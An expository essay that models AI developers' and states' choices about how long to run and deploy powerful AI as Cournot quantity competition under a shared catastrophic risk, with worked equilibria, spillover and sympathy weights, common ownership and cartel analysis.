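# Cournot competition as a model of AI developers' runtime and deployment choices

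## Quantity competition and the meaning of runtime

Cournot competition is an economic model of a market with few sellers. Each seller decides how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given, and all of them sell at the same price, which depends on their combined output. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the model in 1838. The economics dictionary entry *Cournot Competition* (Daughety 2019) describes it as the main tool for analysing imperfect competition, the range of markets between monopoly and a market of many small sellers.

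Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the states that host them, face a similar decision about how much to run and deploy their systems. Whoever runs the systems gets much of the benefit, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful system could affect everyone. Whether Cournot's model fits this decision depends partly on which quantity developers are choosing, since "runtime" can mean at least three different things. Revenue may depend on a different quantity than harm does.

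### Two springs and one price

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, Cournot imagined two proprietors who own identical springs and sell water to the same buyers. Since the water is the same, both must sell at the same price, which falls as the total quantity for sale rises. Each proprietor chooses a quantity independently of the other, a restriction that Cournot called "very essential".

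Some numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Let Q be the total quantity on sale, let the price be 100 − Q, and let each unit cost 10 to produce. If the firms together bring 60 units to market, the price is 40, because at 40 buyers want exactly 60 units. No firm announces that price. Textbooks often picture a middleman who collects everyone's output and finds the price at which all of it sells. (Another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, later objected that real sellers would undercut each other on price.)

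A monopolist in this market earns a profit of (100 − Q − 10) × Q, or (90 − Q) × Q. Each additional unit brings in some revenue but lowers the price of all the others. Profit peaks at 45 units, where the price is 55 and the profit is 2,025.

Now let a second firm enter, and write q₁ and q₂ for the two outputs. Firm 1 earns (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. It cannot control q₂, so it treats q₂ as a fixed number and looks for the q₁ at which one more unit would add nothing to its profit. That condition is 90 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, which gives

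q₁ = (90 − q₂) / 2.

Economists call this a reaction function, which gives a player's best choice for each possible choice by its rival. By symmetry, Firm 2's reaction function is q₂ = (90 − q₁) / 2. Both equations hold only when each firm sells 30 units. The total is then 60, the price is 40, and each firm earns 30 per unit, for a profit of 900.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If firm 2 stays at 30 and firm 1 sells 31, the price drops to 39 and firm 1 earns 29 × 31 = 899, less than the 900 it earns by selling 30. If firm 1 sells 29 instead, the price rises to 41 and it earns 31 × 29, also 899.

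Each firm could earn 1,012.50 instead of 900 if they split the monopoly output and sold 22.5 each. But a firm that expects its rival to stay at 22.5 does best by selling 33.75, which earns it about 1,139 and leaves the rival with about 759. Cournot recognized that both producers do best under joint restraint but can maintain it only through what he called "a formal engagement".

### More firms, more output

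The same reasoning extends to any number of firms. Daughety adds up the firms' separate profit conditions into a single equation for the whole industry. In this market, with n identical firms, that equation reads n(100 − Q) − Q = 10n, and it solves to

Q = 90n / (n + 1).

Each firm sells 90 / (n + 1), and the price is 10 + 90 / (n + 1). Price-taking firms, which each assume their own output is too small to affect the price, would expand output until the price fell to the unit cost of 10, selling 90 in total.

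| Firms | Each sells | Total output | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 506.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 19 | 81 |
| Price-taking firms | very little | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Total output rises with every entrant, though by less each time. This result does not require a straight-line demand curve. Daughety reports a proof that, among identical firms, entry lowers the price so long as the cost of an extra unit does not fall too steeply as a firm grows. When the firms' products differ, however, entry can raise the price.

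In this model, a difference in costs between the two firms affects each firm's share of output, but total output depends only on the average of their costs. If one firm's unit cost is 5 and the other's is 15, the lower-cost firm sells 35 and the higher-cost firm sells 25, so the total is still 60. Knowing which firm has the lower cost therefore helps little in predicting the total.

### Reactions and side effects

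Cournot described how the two firms might reach 30 each by responding to each other in turn. Suppose firm 1 begins at the monopoly output of 45. Firm 2's best reply is 22.5, firm 1 then moves to 33.75, and firm 2 moves to 28.125. Their outputs converge to 30 because each firm offsets only half of any change in its rival's output. Daughety notes that using this back-and-forth process to justify a one-shot game has drawn a good deal of criticism. At every step, each firm wrongly expects its rival's output to stay the same. The Nash interpretation instead requires only that each firm's expectation about the other be correct at the equilibrium.

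*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1985, distinguishes strategic substitutes from strategic complements. Choices are strategic substitutes when more from one player lowers the rival's best response, so the reaction function slopes downward. For example, if firm 2 sells 10 more units, firm 1 does best to sell 5 fewer. Choices are strategic complements when more from one player raises the rival's best response. If one petrol station raises its price, for instance, the station across the road usually does best to raise its own. The distinction depends on how a player's choice affects the rival's marginal profit, meaning its gain from doing a little more, rather than its total profit. A rival's expansion can greatly reduce a firm's total profit and still make the firm's next unit more profitable to sell.

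Bulow and colleagues showed that quantity competition and price competition can each produce either substitutes or complements, depending on demand. Suppose that buyers always spend 4,000 in total, so that the price is 4,000 / Q, and that the unit cost is 10. A firm does best to sell 75 units if its rival sells 25, and 84 if its rival sells 36. The firms choose quantities, as in Cournot's model, yet a firm produces more when its rival does, until the rival's output reaches 100 units. Beyond that, it produces less as its rival produces more. Whether one AI developer's restraint would lead another to expand therefore depends on the payoffs, and modeling the developers as Cournot competitors does not settle it.

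An externality is an effect on others that a party ignores when making a choice, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The water market already contains a mild one. At the Cournot equilibrium, if firm 1 sells one more unit, the price falls by 1 and firm 2 loses about 30 on the 30 units it sells. Firm 1 ignores that loss, so the two firms sell more than would maximise their joint profit. But buyers gain what the sellers lose, so the price cut does not make society as a whole poorer.

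Suppose that each unit also does damage worth 45 to bystanders, who neither buy nor sell. The best total for everyone together is now 45 units, where the price of 55 equals the production cost of 10 plus the damage of 45. A monopolist happens to sell exactly 45 units, while two Cournot firms overshoot by 15 and nine overshoot by 36. Every entrant after the first therefore moves the market further from the best total, whereas without the damage the best total would be 90 and every entrant would move the market closer to it. This reversal is much of the reason for applying Cournot's model of water-sellers to dangerous technology.

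### Three meanings of runtime

The quantity in Cournot's model is litres of water, an unambiguous unit, but choosing what to count as the quantity for AI takes more care.

Runtime can mean how long someone uses a powerful system. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) is an economic model that weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In it, a planner chooses T, which the paper calls "the intensity of using the A.I." and measures in periods of use. The Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, described T as "years of use" in its summary of a talk by Jones. In the simplest version of the model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so T is more like an amount of use than a length of time.

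Runtime can also mean computing power. Developers use some of their chips for research and training and the rest for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two uses over that year, and the inference half served around a billion people.

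Runtime can also mean the number of copies at work and how widely they are deployed. In the Epoch AI article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded that OpenAI had enough inference computing for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. They divided the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that the models process in a day by the number that a person gets through in a working day of reading, thinking and writing. The result measures the amount of work done, expressed as a number of workers.

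These quantities can change independently. Take a data centre with 1,000 chips that runs for two years. If a copy of the model needs one chip, 1,000 copies can work side by side. If the developer gives each copy ten chips so that it can reason at greater length, only 100 can, although the years and the total computing power are the same. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same point about the industry at large, arguing that the more computing a developer uses on each request, the fewer copies it can serve at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives separate figures for copies, speed and computing, projecting that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6 percent of its computing.

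The product AI developers sell most closely resembles computing power. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, classes subscriptions, business seats and metered use by customers' own software as selling access. All of these rely on inference, which is naturally measured in tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that nobody can store or resell a token. A developer therefore cannot build up stock in a quiet month to sell in a busy one, and must run what it sells at the time of sale. This helps the comparison with Cournot, because the quantity a developer sells is the same as the quantity it runs for customers.

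Other features of the market fit Cournot's model less well. His springs produced identical water, whereas *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* cites prices from $0.15 per million tokens for a small OpenAI model to $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus, a hundredfold spread that reflects differences in quality. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee also pay nothing extra for each additional request, so revenue is only loosely tied to token use. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) sets these complications aside. It treats inference as a single good with one price, at which supply equals demand, and assumes that the quantity buyers want does not rise as the price goes up. This provides the demand side of Cournot's model, but the model also requires a small number of sellers who each know that their own output affects the price, which a demand curve alone cannot establish.

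In Jones's model, danger comes from using the system over time, whether or not anyone pays for that use. A developer that runs a powerful model only for its own research sells nothing but still exposes the world to whatever risk the model carries. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, so unsold use is not a small exception. Computing power and the number of copies can still matter by changing how dangerous a year of use is. For example, if a system spread across a million machines is harder to shut down than one in a single building, the danger per year should rise with the number of copies. Jones's formula instead holds the danger per year fixed, so T, the number of years of use, is the cleanest quantity for a model of shared risk, even though no developer bills customers for it.

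### Hazard rates and survival

The danger per year is a hazard rate, written δ: the chance of catastrophe in a unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If δ stays constant, the probability of surviving T years of use is

S(T) = e^(−δT).

With δ at 1 percent a year and T at 40 years, the probability of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 33 percent, rather than the 40 percent obtained by adding forty annual risks of 1 percent, because the risk in year 30 matters only if the world has survived the first 29. At 2 percent a year, the probability of survival falls to 45 percent. Jones describes both rates as "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off shifts, so the 67 percent is an illustration, not an estimate of the danger from AI.

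A constant rate also assumes that the fortieth year of use is exactly as dangerous as the first. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a case in which the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when AI makes consumption grow exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by 0.05 percentage points a year. It reaches 2 percent in year 40, and the chance of surviving to that point is 67 percent, the same as under the constant rate. After 80 years, the chance of survival is 45 percent under the constant hazard but about 20 percent under the rising one. Analysts who agree on the danger of the first 40 years could therefore still disagree sharply about whether to continue.

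With several players, the hazards may combine. A bloc here means a state, or a group of states that acts as one player in its AI decisions. If one bloc runs a powerful system for 20 years at a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 82 percent. If a second bloc does the same and the hazards add, the chance drops to 67 percent for both. The second bloc's choice lowers the first bloc's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points, and the second bloc ignores this harm if it weighs only its own citizens' lives. Economists would call the ignored harm a risk externality.

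## The case for modelling runtime as a Cournot quantity

When the hazards from two blocs add together, each bloc affects the other through the chance of survival. A year of use lowers that chance by the same proportion whichever bloc it occurs in. Cournot's spring owners affect each other in much the same way through the price, which a litre from either spring lowers by the same amount.

The likeness extends to the algebra. A spring owner with no costs earns the price multiplied by the quantity it sells. If a bloc's benefit from AI is proportional to its runtime, T₁, and a catastrophe would wipe that benefit out, then its expected benefit is proportional to e^(−δ(T₁+T₂)) × T₁. This has the same form as the spring owner's profit, with the chance of survival, e^(−δ(T₁+T₂)), in place of the price and runtime in place of the quantity.

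### What else the two cases share

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a series of interactions between two main actors, the United States and China. Each picks its own policy, as each spring owner in Cournot's example picks its own output, and nobody sets the total in either case.

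Cournot's model also needs quantities that players cannot quickly change after seeing their rivals' choices, and computing capacity comes close to that. TechDefused's *The AI Reckoning* puts the build time for a data centre at 18 to 24 months and the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at roughly $50 billion. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the need to decide now how much computing to buy, at the risk of buying too little to serve customers or too much to pay for. A developer that orders chips two years ahead fixes much of its quantity before it learns what its rivals ordered.

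Slow data centre construction supports a Cournot model of deployment over the next two years better than it supports one in which a bloc settles on decades of use at the outset. Data centres limit how much a developer can run, but the developer can always run less by switching machines off. Idle chips earn nothing, so it has a strong reason to keep them busy, but it can change that plan far faster than it can build a data centre. A runtime of 40 years would also span twenty or more rounds of construction, and the developer could reconsider at each one.

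A bloc that runs a dangerous system endangers itself, whereas ordinary pollution may not harm the polluter. The bloc therefore has some reason to stop even if it cares about no one else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a catastrophe that harms all players alike, but its players choose when to act rather than how much to run. The Cournot model can show how strongly a bloc's self-interest restrains it when a rival is also running a system.

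### Who has made the comparison

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would settle into a "Cournot equilibrium" of perhaps three or four firms, as cloud computing has, with modest but positive profit margins. He was explaining why competition would not drive those margins to zero, and he did not connect the idea to shared danger. A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, objects that models increasingly help to build their successors, so a leader might extend its lead and take most of the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) also applies the Cournot model to AI, but uses it to study collusion among language models that are themselves the sellers.

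Work that builds on Jones's model includes a shared danger but mostly leaves out rival developers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses and ordinary economic growth but keeps a single planner. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, assumes that society can decide about AI collectively and calls this "a big if!" Currie (2026) comes closest in a draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, where two teams choose their AI use at the same time. But only the winner's use creates danger, so the danger does not depend on the teams' total use. No published work appears to treat runtime under a shared risk of catastrophe as a Cournot quantity, so the case has to be pieced together from related models.

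### One planner and 40 years

In Jones's model, each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate g. Consumption starts at 1, so after T years it equals e^(gT), and survivors live at that level forever. With what economists call log utility, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to well-being however rich the person already is. Utility is then ū + gT, where ū is the value of being alive at today's living standards and death counts as zero. The planner maximises this utility multiplied by the chance of survival:

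(ū + gT) · e^(−δT).

The number of people and the rate at which the planner discounts the future multiply this whole expression, so neither affects the best T.

One more year of use adds g to everyone's utility but carries a chance δ of losing everything, which by then is worth ū + gT. The planner should stop when the two are equal, at g = δ(ū + gT). Rearranged, this is

T* = 1/δ − ū/g.

Jones sets g at 10 percent a year and takes ū from estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. Those estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times consumption per person, so ū = 6. With δ at 1 percent, T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, the world has a 67 percent chance of surviving, and expected utility is 6.7, compared with 6 if nobody uses the AI.

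The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for an expected gain of about a tenth. The planner stops at 40 years because growth has made life more valuable, raising utility from 6 to 10, and a 1 percent chance of losing 10 cancels the 0.1 that another year would add. At a hazard of 2 percent, the formula gives a negative number, so the planner never switches the AI on.

The best runtime depends about as much on two other assumptions as on the hazard. The first is log utility, under which well-being has no ceiling. If well-being has a ceiling and extra consumption loses its value faster (Jones's case γ = 2), the best runtime at a 1 percent hazard is only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 percent at a 4 percent risk of extinction. The second is that the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off. *An Extension for EAs* allows 2 percent annual growth without AI and spreads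 the risk over time, and in one of its calibrations these changes cut the best runtime from 37 years to 15. The log version's 40-year result should therefore not be taken as a recommendation, but that version is still a convenient base for a game with rivals because its algebra is short.

### Two blocs

Jones's model has no rivals. The following extension to two blocs is an illustration, and none of its results are his. Let bloc i run its systems for Tᵢ years and its rival, bloc j, for Tⱼ years. Their hazards add, and bloc i's payoff is

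(ū + g(Tᵢ + sTⱼ)) · e^(−δ(T₁+T₂)).

The spillover, s, is the benefit that a year of one bloc's runtime brings to the other, as a share of what it brings the bloc itself. If new medicines and ideas cross borders, s is positive. If a bloc uses its AI to coerce the other, s can be negative. Bloc i treats Tⱼ as fixed, as a Cournot firm would. With Jones's numbers, its best response is

Tᵢ = 40 − sTⱼ.

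If all benefits stay at home (s = 0), each bloc runs for 40 years whatever the other does. The rival's 40 years put bloc i in much greater danger, but they don't change its choice, because that danger scales down the expected gains and losses from an extra year equally. If the rival's systems destroy the world, bloc i loses both the growth from its own extra year and the lives that the extra year would have put at risk. Its choice therefore depends only on the worlds in which the rival's systems cause no catastrophe, and in those it faces the same trade-off as Jones's planner.

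Total runtime is 80 years, the chance of survival is 45 percent, and each bloc gets 4.5, which is less than the 6 it would get with no AI at all. Neither bloc can do better by abstaining alone, because a bloc that stays at zero while its rival runs for 40 years bears the rival's danger without any growth of its own and gets 4.0. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar outcome in a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

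Spillovers change how long each bloc runs:

| Spillover (s) | Each bloc runs (years) | Total (years) | Chance of survival | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 80 | 160 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 45% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 59% | 5.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 6.7 |

At s = 0.5, each bloc gets part of its growth from the other's use, so it has more to lose from another year of its own use. If the rival runs for 20 years, bloc i cuts back from 40 to 30. At s = −0.5, the rival's use makes bloc i poorer, so it has less to lose. If one bloc plans 40 years, the other responds with 60, the first moves to 70, and they converge on 80 each. At s = 1, both blocs gain equally from any year of use, and every division of 40 years between them is an equilibrium.

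Bloc i always stops when its utility reaches 10, so the payoffs in the table differ only because the chances of survival differ. Each bloc does better than with no AI only if s is above about 0.57, meaning that more than half the benefit of a year's use reaches the other bloc.

The outcome also depends on the hazard, δ. With no spillovers, both blocs prefer running together to abstaining together if δ is below about 0.34 percent a year. Between 0.34 and 1.67 percent, both run although both would be better off without AI, and above 1.67 percent neither runs. A forum discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a range comparable to the first, at very low risk, where both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing.

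A poorer bloc chooses a longer runtime because its people have less to lose. Under Currie's version of Jones's formula, which lets starting consumption vary, the richer of two blocs would run for 40 years on its own, and a bloc that starts with half as much consumption would run for about 47. If both run and s = 0.5, the richer bloc runs for 22 years and the poorer one for 36. Total runtime depends only on the average of the two blocs' stand-alone choices, just as the total in the water market depended only on the average of the firms' costs.

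The response Tᵢ = 40 − sTⱼ also keeps its slope if well-being has a ceiling, but with γ = 2 the intercept falls from 40 to 4.5. Two blocs without spillovers then run AI for 4.5 years each and survive with a probability of 91 percent. Their expected well-being is 5.8, compared with 6 without AI, which is a much smaller loss than when well-being has no ceiling.

### What decides the slope

The test for other kinds of benefit is short. Write u for bloc i's utility if the world survives, so that its payoff is u · e^(−δ(T₁+T₂)). Bloc i stops when its gain from one more year of its own runtime equals δu, the loss it risks. Now let the rival run for one more year. Let uⱼ be the resulting change in bloc i's utility, and uᵢⱼ the change in bloc i's gain from its own next year. The gain shifts by uᵢⱼ and the risked loss shifts by δuⱼ, so the reaction function has the same sign of slope as

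uᵢⱼ − δuⱼ.

A rival's runtime can therefore lead bloc i to run less, if it lowers what bloc i gains from running more, or to run more, if it lowers what bloc i has to lose. In the running example, the rival's use never changes the gain from bloc i's next year, so uᵢⱼ is zero. The rival's use does change bloc i's utility by gs, so the slope has the sign of −δgs.

In Cournot's water market, a rival's expansion harms a firm and makes that firm cut back. In the running example, both effects occur only when s is between 0 and 1. At zero or below, the rival's use harms bloc i but doesn't make it cut back. At 1, an extra year of use by the rival brings bloc i as much benefit as danger, and above 1 the benefit exceeds the danger. The strict Cournot pattern therefore requires rivals to share some but not all of the benefits of AI, which fits poorly with a hostile race.

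Two changes to the example make the pattern easier to obtain. Suppose first that the blocs sell AI services to the same customers, and that each year of the rival's use lowers the growth bloc i gets from a year of its own use by 0.05 percentage points. A rival that runs for 20 years reduces bloc i's growth rate from 10 to 9 percent. Bloc i has less to lose, but it also gains less from each further year, and the second effect is larger as long as bloc i runs for less than 100 years. Its best response falls from 40 years to 33, and in equilibrium each bloc runs for about 30. This is the closest analogue to the price effect in the water market, because the rival's output makes the next unit less worth producing.

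The other change is to let the danger per year rise with total use. For example, the hazard could start at zero and rise by 0.025 percentage points with every year that either bloc runs. A single bloc would still stop at 40 years, where the hazard reaches 1 percent. But if its rival runs for 40 years, the bloc now does best to run for only 14, because each of its own years has become more dangerous. With no spillovers, the two blocs settle at about 24 years each and have a 75 percent chance of surviving. A rising hazard adds a negative term to the test, equal to the rate of increase multiplied by u. Currie thinks rising danger per unit of AI use is a more realistic deterrent in an actual race than the falling value of winning, which is the deterrent in his own model.

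The Cournot case is therefore strongest when the market is crowded or the hazard rises with use. The response is flat at s = 0 because Jones assumed a constant hazard for simplicity, and nobody has measured how the danger from AI changes with use.

A different rule for who creates the danger can make a team's response slope upward. In Currie's model, the leading team runs for 40 years if that is enough to win, and otherwise runs just enough to stay ahead of its rival, so its response rises with the rival's use. He takes Jones's values and adds a 30 percent loss of consumption for the loser and a lead worth 1.8 years of use. The winner then uses 139 years' worth of AI, compared with an optimum of 40, and its expected utility is 4.9. Although the teams simultaneously choose quantities measured in the same units as Jones's T, the result is nothing like that of the water market.

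### Conditions for a good fit

Taken together, the example and its variants suggest six conditions under which a Cournot model describes developers' or blocs' runtime well.

- The players choose at the same time, or at least without seeing each other's choices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study firms that watch each other's progress and can respond to it. When they let firms hide their internal capabilities until deployment, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. If responses are flat, as at s = 0, this condition hardly matters, since seeing the rival's choice would not change one's own.

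- The amounts are hard to revise. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any moment, which makes restraint conditional on the other's behaviour in a way that a single choice of quantity cannot be.

- The danger depends on total use, so that a year in one bloc is as dangerous as a year in the other. The condition fails under a frontier hazard, where only the most advanced system creates danger.

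- Responses slope downward, whether because some benefits spill over, because the blocs compete for the same customers or because the hazard rises with total use.

- The players put no weight on one another's losses. A bloc that gave its rival's losses even a modest weight, w, would run for less time than its reaction function implies here.

- The players share roughly the same beliefs about risk. With no spillovers, a bloc that puts the hazard at 0.5 percent a year would run for 140 years, one that puts it at 1 percent would run for 40, and one that puts it at 2 percent would not start. Each can still respond to a known quantity chosen by the other, but a bloc that assumes its rival shares its own estimate could mispredict the rival's runtime by a century.

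## What changes when developers count one another's losses

In the running example, each bloc ignores the danger that its AI use creates for the other. An obvious objection to a Cournot model of AI is that it assumes this indifference, even though governments have allies abroad and AI companies employ people who care what happens to strangers.

The game already includes a bloc's fear of its own destruction, which is the only reason a bloc ever stops. In a race to move first, even this fear may not restrain a bloc, because a loss that everyone shares can cancel out of its decision. Concern for the rival's people is a separate motive, and it can be weak or strong. A binding agreement can work without that concern, because it can hold blocs that care nothing for each other to the choice that is best for the group.

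### A weight on the rival's losses

Let w be the weight that a bloc gives to its rival's losses, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). Bloc i now maximises its own payoff plus w times its rival's. With no spillovers, it stops when the gain from one more year equals the whole loss it counts:

g = δ[(ū + gTᵢ) + w(ū + gTⱼ)].

With Jones's numbers, bloc i's best response is Tᵢ = 40 − 60w − wTⱼ. If both blocs use the same weight, each runs for

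T = 100/(1 + w) − 60

years, or not at all where the formula gives a negative number.

| Weight (w) | Each bloc runs (years) | Chance of survival | Own payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45% | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 67% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 88% | 5.8 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 | 100% | 6.0 |

If each bloc gives the other's losses a quarter of the weight it gives its own, runtime halves and the blocs recover more than half of what they lose by acting separately. At a weight of two-thirds or more, neither bloc switches its AI on. Leaving both AIs off is also the joint optimum, because the first year of use adds 0.1 to one bloc's utility but puts 0.06 at risk in each bloc, or 0.12 in total. A ceiling on well-being doesn't change the two-thirds threshold, because the first year's gain and the initial stakes stay the same.

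The joint optimum is zero only because the benefits stay at home and the hazard is 1 percent a year. If half of each year's benefit spills over (s = 0.5), the best total is 20 years, but the blocs run 53 when each considers only itself. If there are no spillovers but the hazard is 0.5 percent, the best choice is 40 years each, but blocs deciding separately run 140 each. When there are more blocs, each puts more others at risk, so it can give less weight to any one of them and still choose not to run its AI. With five blocs at the original hazard, a weight of one-sixth on each of the other four is enough to keep every AI off.

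Sympathy also makes a bloc's run time depend on its rival's, which it didn't at w = 0. A bloc with a positive weight cuts back when its rival runs for longer, because the rival's people have become richer and have more to lose. A caring bloc can therefore end up doing most of the cutting back. If one bloc has a weight of 0.25 and the other has none, the first runs for 15 years and the second still runs for 40. The first bloc's own payoff falls from 4.5 to 4.3, and the second's rises to 5.8.

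### Sympathy between companies

Economists have long used such a weight. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*, study firms that maximise their own profit plus λ times their rivals' profits, and call λ the "Edgeworth coefficient of effective sympathy", after the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. In the two-firm water market, each firm would sell 90/(3 + λ) units. Each firm's output falls from 30 units at λ = 0 to 22.5 at λ = 1, which is half the monopoly output.

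Under common ownership, the same investors hold shares in competing firms, so a manager who serves those investors has a financial reason to protect the rival's profits too. *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition* gives a formula for the weight the manager puts on the rival's profits, and traces similar ideas to papers from the 1980s. The weight is a ratio of two sums over the firm's shareholders. The numerator adds up each shareholder's control over the firm multiplied by its stake in the rival, and the denominator adds up each shareholder's control over the firm multiplied by its stake in the firm itself.

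Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of each of two companies, a different founder owns the other 80 percent of each, and control matches shareholdings. The weight is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06. If the fund owns half of each company, the weight is 0.5. If it owns 20 percent but thousands of small investors hold the rest, the weight is close to 1, because none of the small investors has much control. The expected restraint therefore depends on how the other shares are divided as well as on the size of the shared investor's stake.

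Evidence on whether common ownership softens competition in practice is disputed, and Vives and Vravosinos cite several studies that find such an effect and several that find little or none. In *A Tale of Two Networks*, Ederer and Pellegrino (2023) describe the incentive as "unilateral", meaning that each firm restrains itself without any agreement. When firms collude, their high prices attract entrants, but an entrant whose owners already hold shares in the existing firms counts some of the profit it would take from them as a loss, and may stay out.

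When a developer counts another's losses because they share investors, it counts only what shareholders stand to lose, which is much less than the total harm a catastrophe would do. An investor with stakes in two AI companies has a financial reason to keep either company from destroying both, but no financial reason to count the lives of people who own no shares.

### When a cartel does some good

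In an ordinary market, sympathy between sellers hurts buyers more than it helps the sellers, which is the usual case against cartels. If the two water firms agree to sell 45 units instead of 60, they gain 225 between them and buyers lose 787.50, so society is 562.50 worse off.

If each unit again does 45 of damage to bystanders, the same agreement spares them 675, which turns the overall loss into a gain of 112.50. Buyers still lose as much as before. In this market, the agreement benefits society as a whole only if the damage exceeds 37.50 per unit.

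The economist James Buchanan made a related argument about taxes in 1969. The standard remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the damage, but a monopolist already holds back output to keep its price up, so the tax can cut output too far. In the water market, a tax equal to damage of 45 per unit would halve the monopolist's sales to 22.5 and lower the total benefit to society from about 1,013 to 759. With nine competing firms, the same tax would raise the total benefit from about 365 to 1,002. The textbook section *Market Structure and Externalities* gives the general rule that a competitive market always produces too much of a harmful good, while a market without full competition may produce too much or too little.

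The water cartel helps bystanders by accident, since it cuts output to raise the price and would do so even if the water were harmless. A group of AI developers has a better reason for restraint, because a catastrophe would destroy its members too. But the group would still count only its own losses, so it might settle on a pace that is profitable for its members but too dangerous for everyone else.

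Agreements between laboratories on pace are therefore an awkward case for competition law. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that antitrust law protects competition that benefits consumers, such as a price war, and that competition that makes companies neglect safety is harmful in the way pollution is. They add that companies can agree on a safety standard and still compete in research.

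Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. US Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, which means weighing an agreement's effects instead of condemning it outright. In Gan's model, a common limit on research leaves more computing power for customers, who get more service at any given level of capability but wait longer for better models. Gan does not claim that this makes an antitrust exemption harmless.

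The distinction works less well for runtime. If runtime means the service developers sell, an agreement to run less is an agreement to restrict output, which is what cartels do. A limit on training new models, or on a developer's internal use of a powerful system, would be easier to defend. Whether customers pay more for a service that was never dangerous matters more than what developers call their agreement.

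### Separating the prize from the danger

The runtime game leaves out the commercial prize for arriving first. Gan's model includes both the prize and the shared danger, so we can use it to estimate how much each contributes to racing. It follows three laboratories through a "takeoff" period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

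Part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, and it builds up each month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both over time. A laboratory that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger from models in use. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month".

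The minimum value that would make a laboratory accept the delay depends on who decides. Under a common rule, all three laboratories arrive together, so delay does not change anyone's chance of winning the prize. It costs them only the discount on later income, 0.25 percent a month, and they should keep slowing down while another month of delay is worth more than that.

A laboratory deciding alone needs a much larger benefit. Its own systems create a third of the industry's danger, so its delay brings only a third of the safety that a delay by all three would bring. It still bears the full cost of its own lost time, which raises the hurdle to 0.75 percent. Delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize, and this contest effect adds another 7.5 points. With N laboratories, Gan's formula for the hurdle is

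Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. The remaining term, κ, measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle comes to about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

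| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

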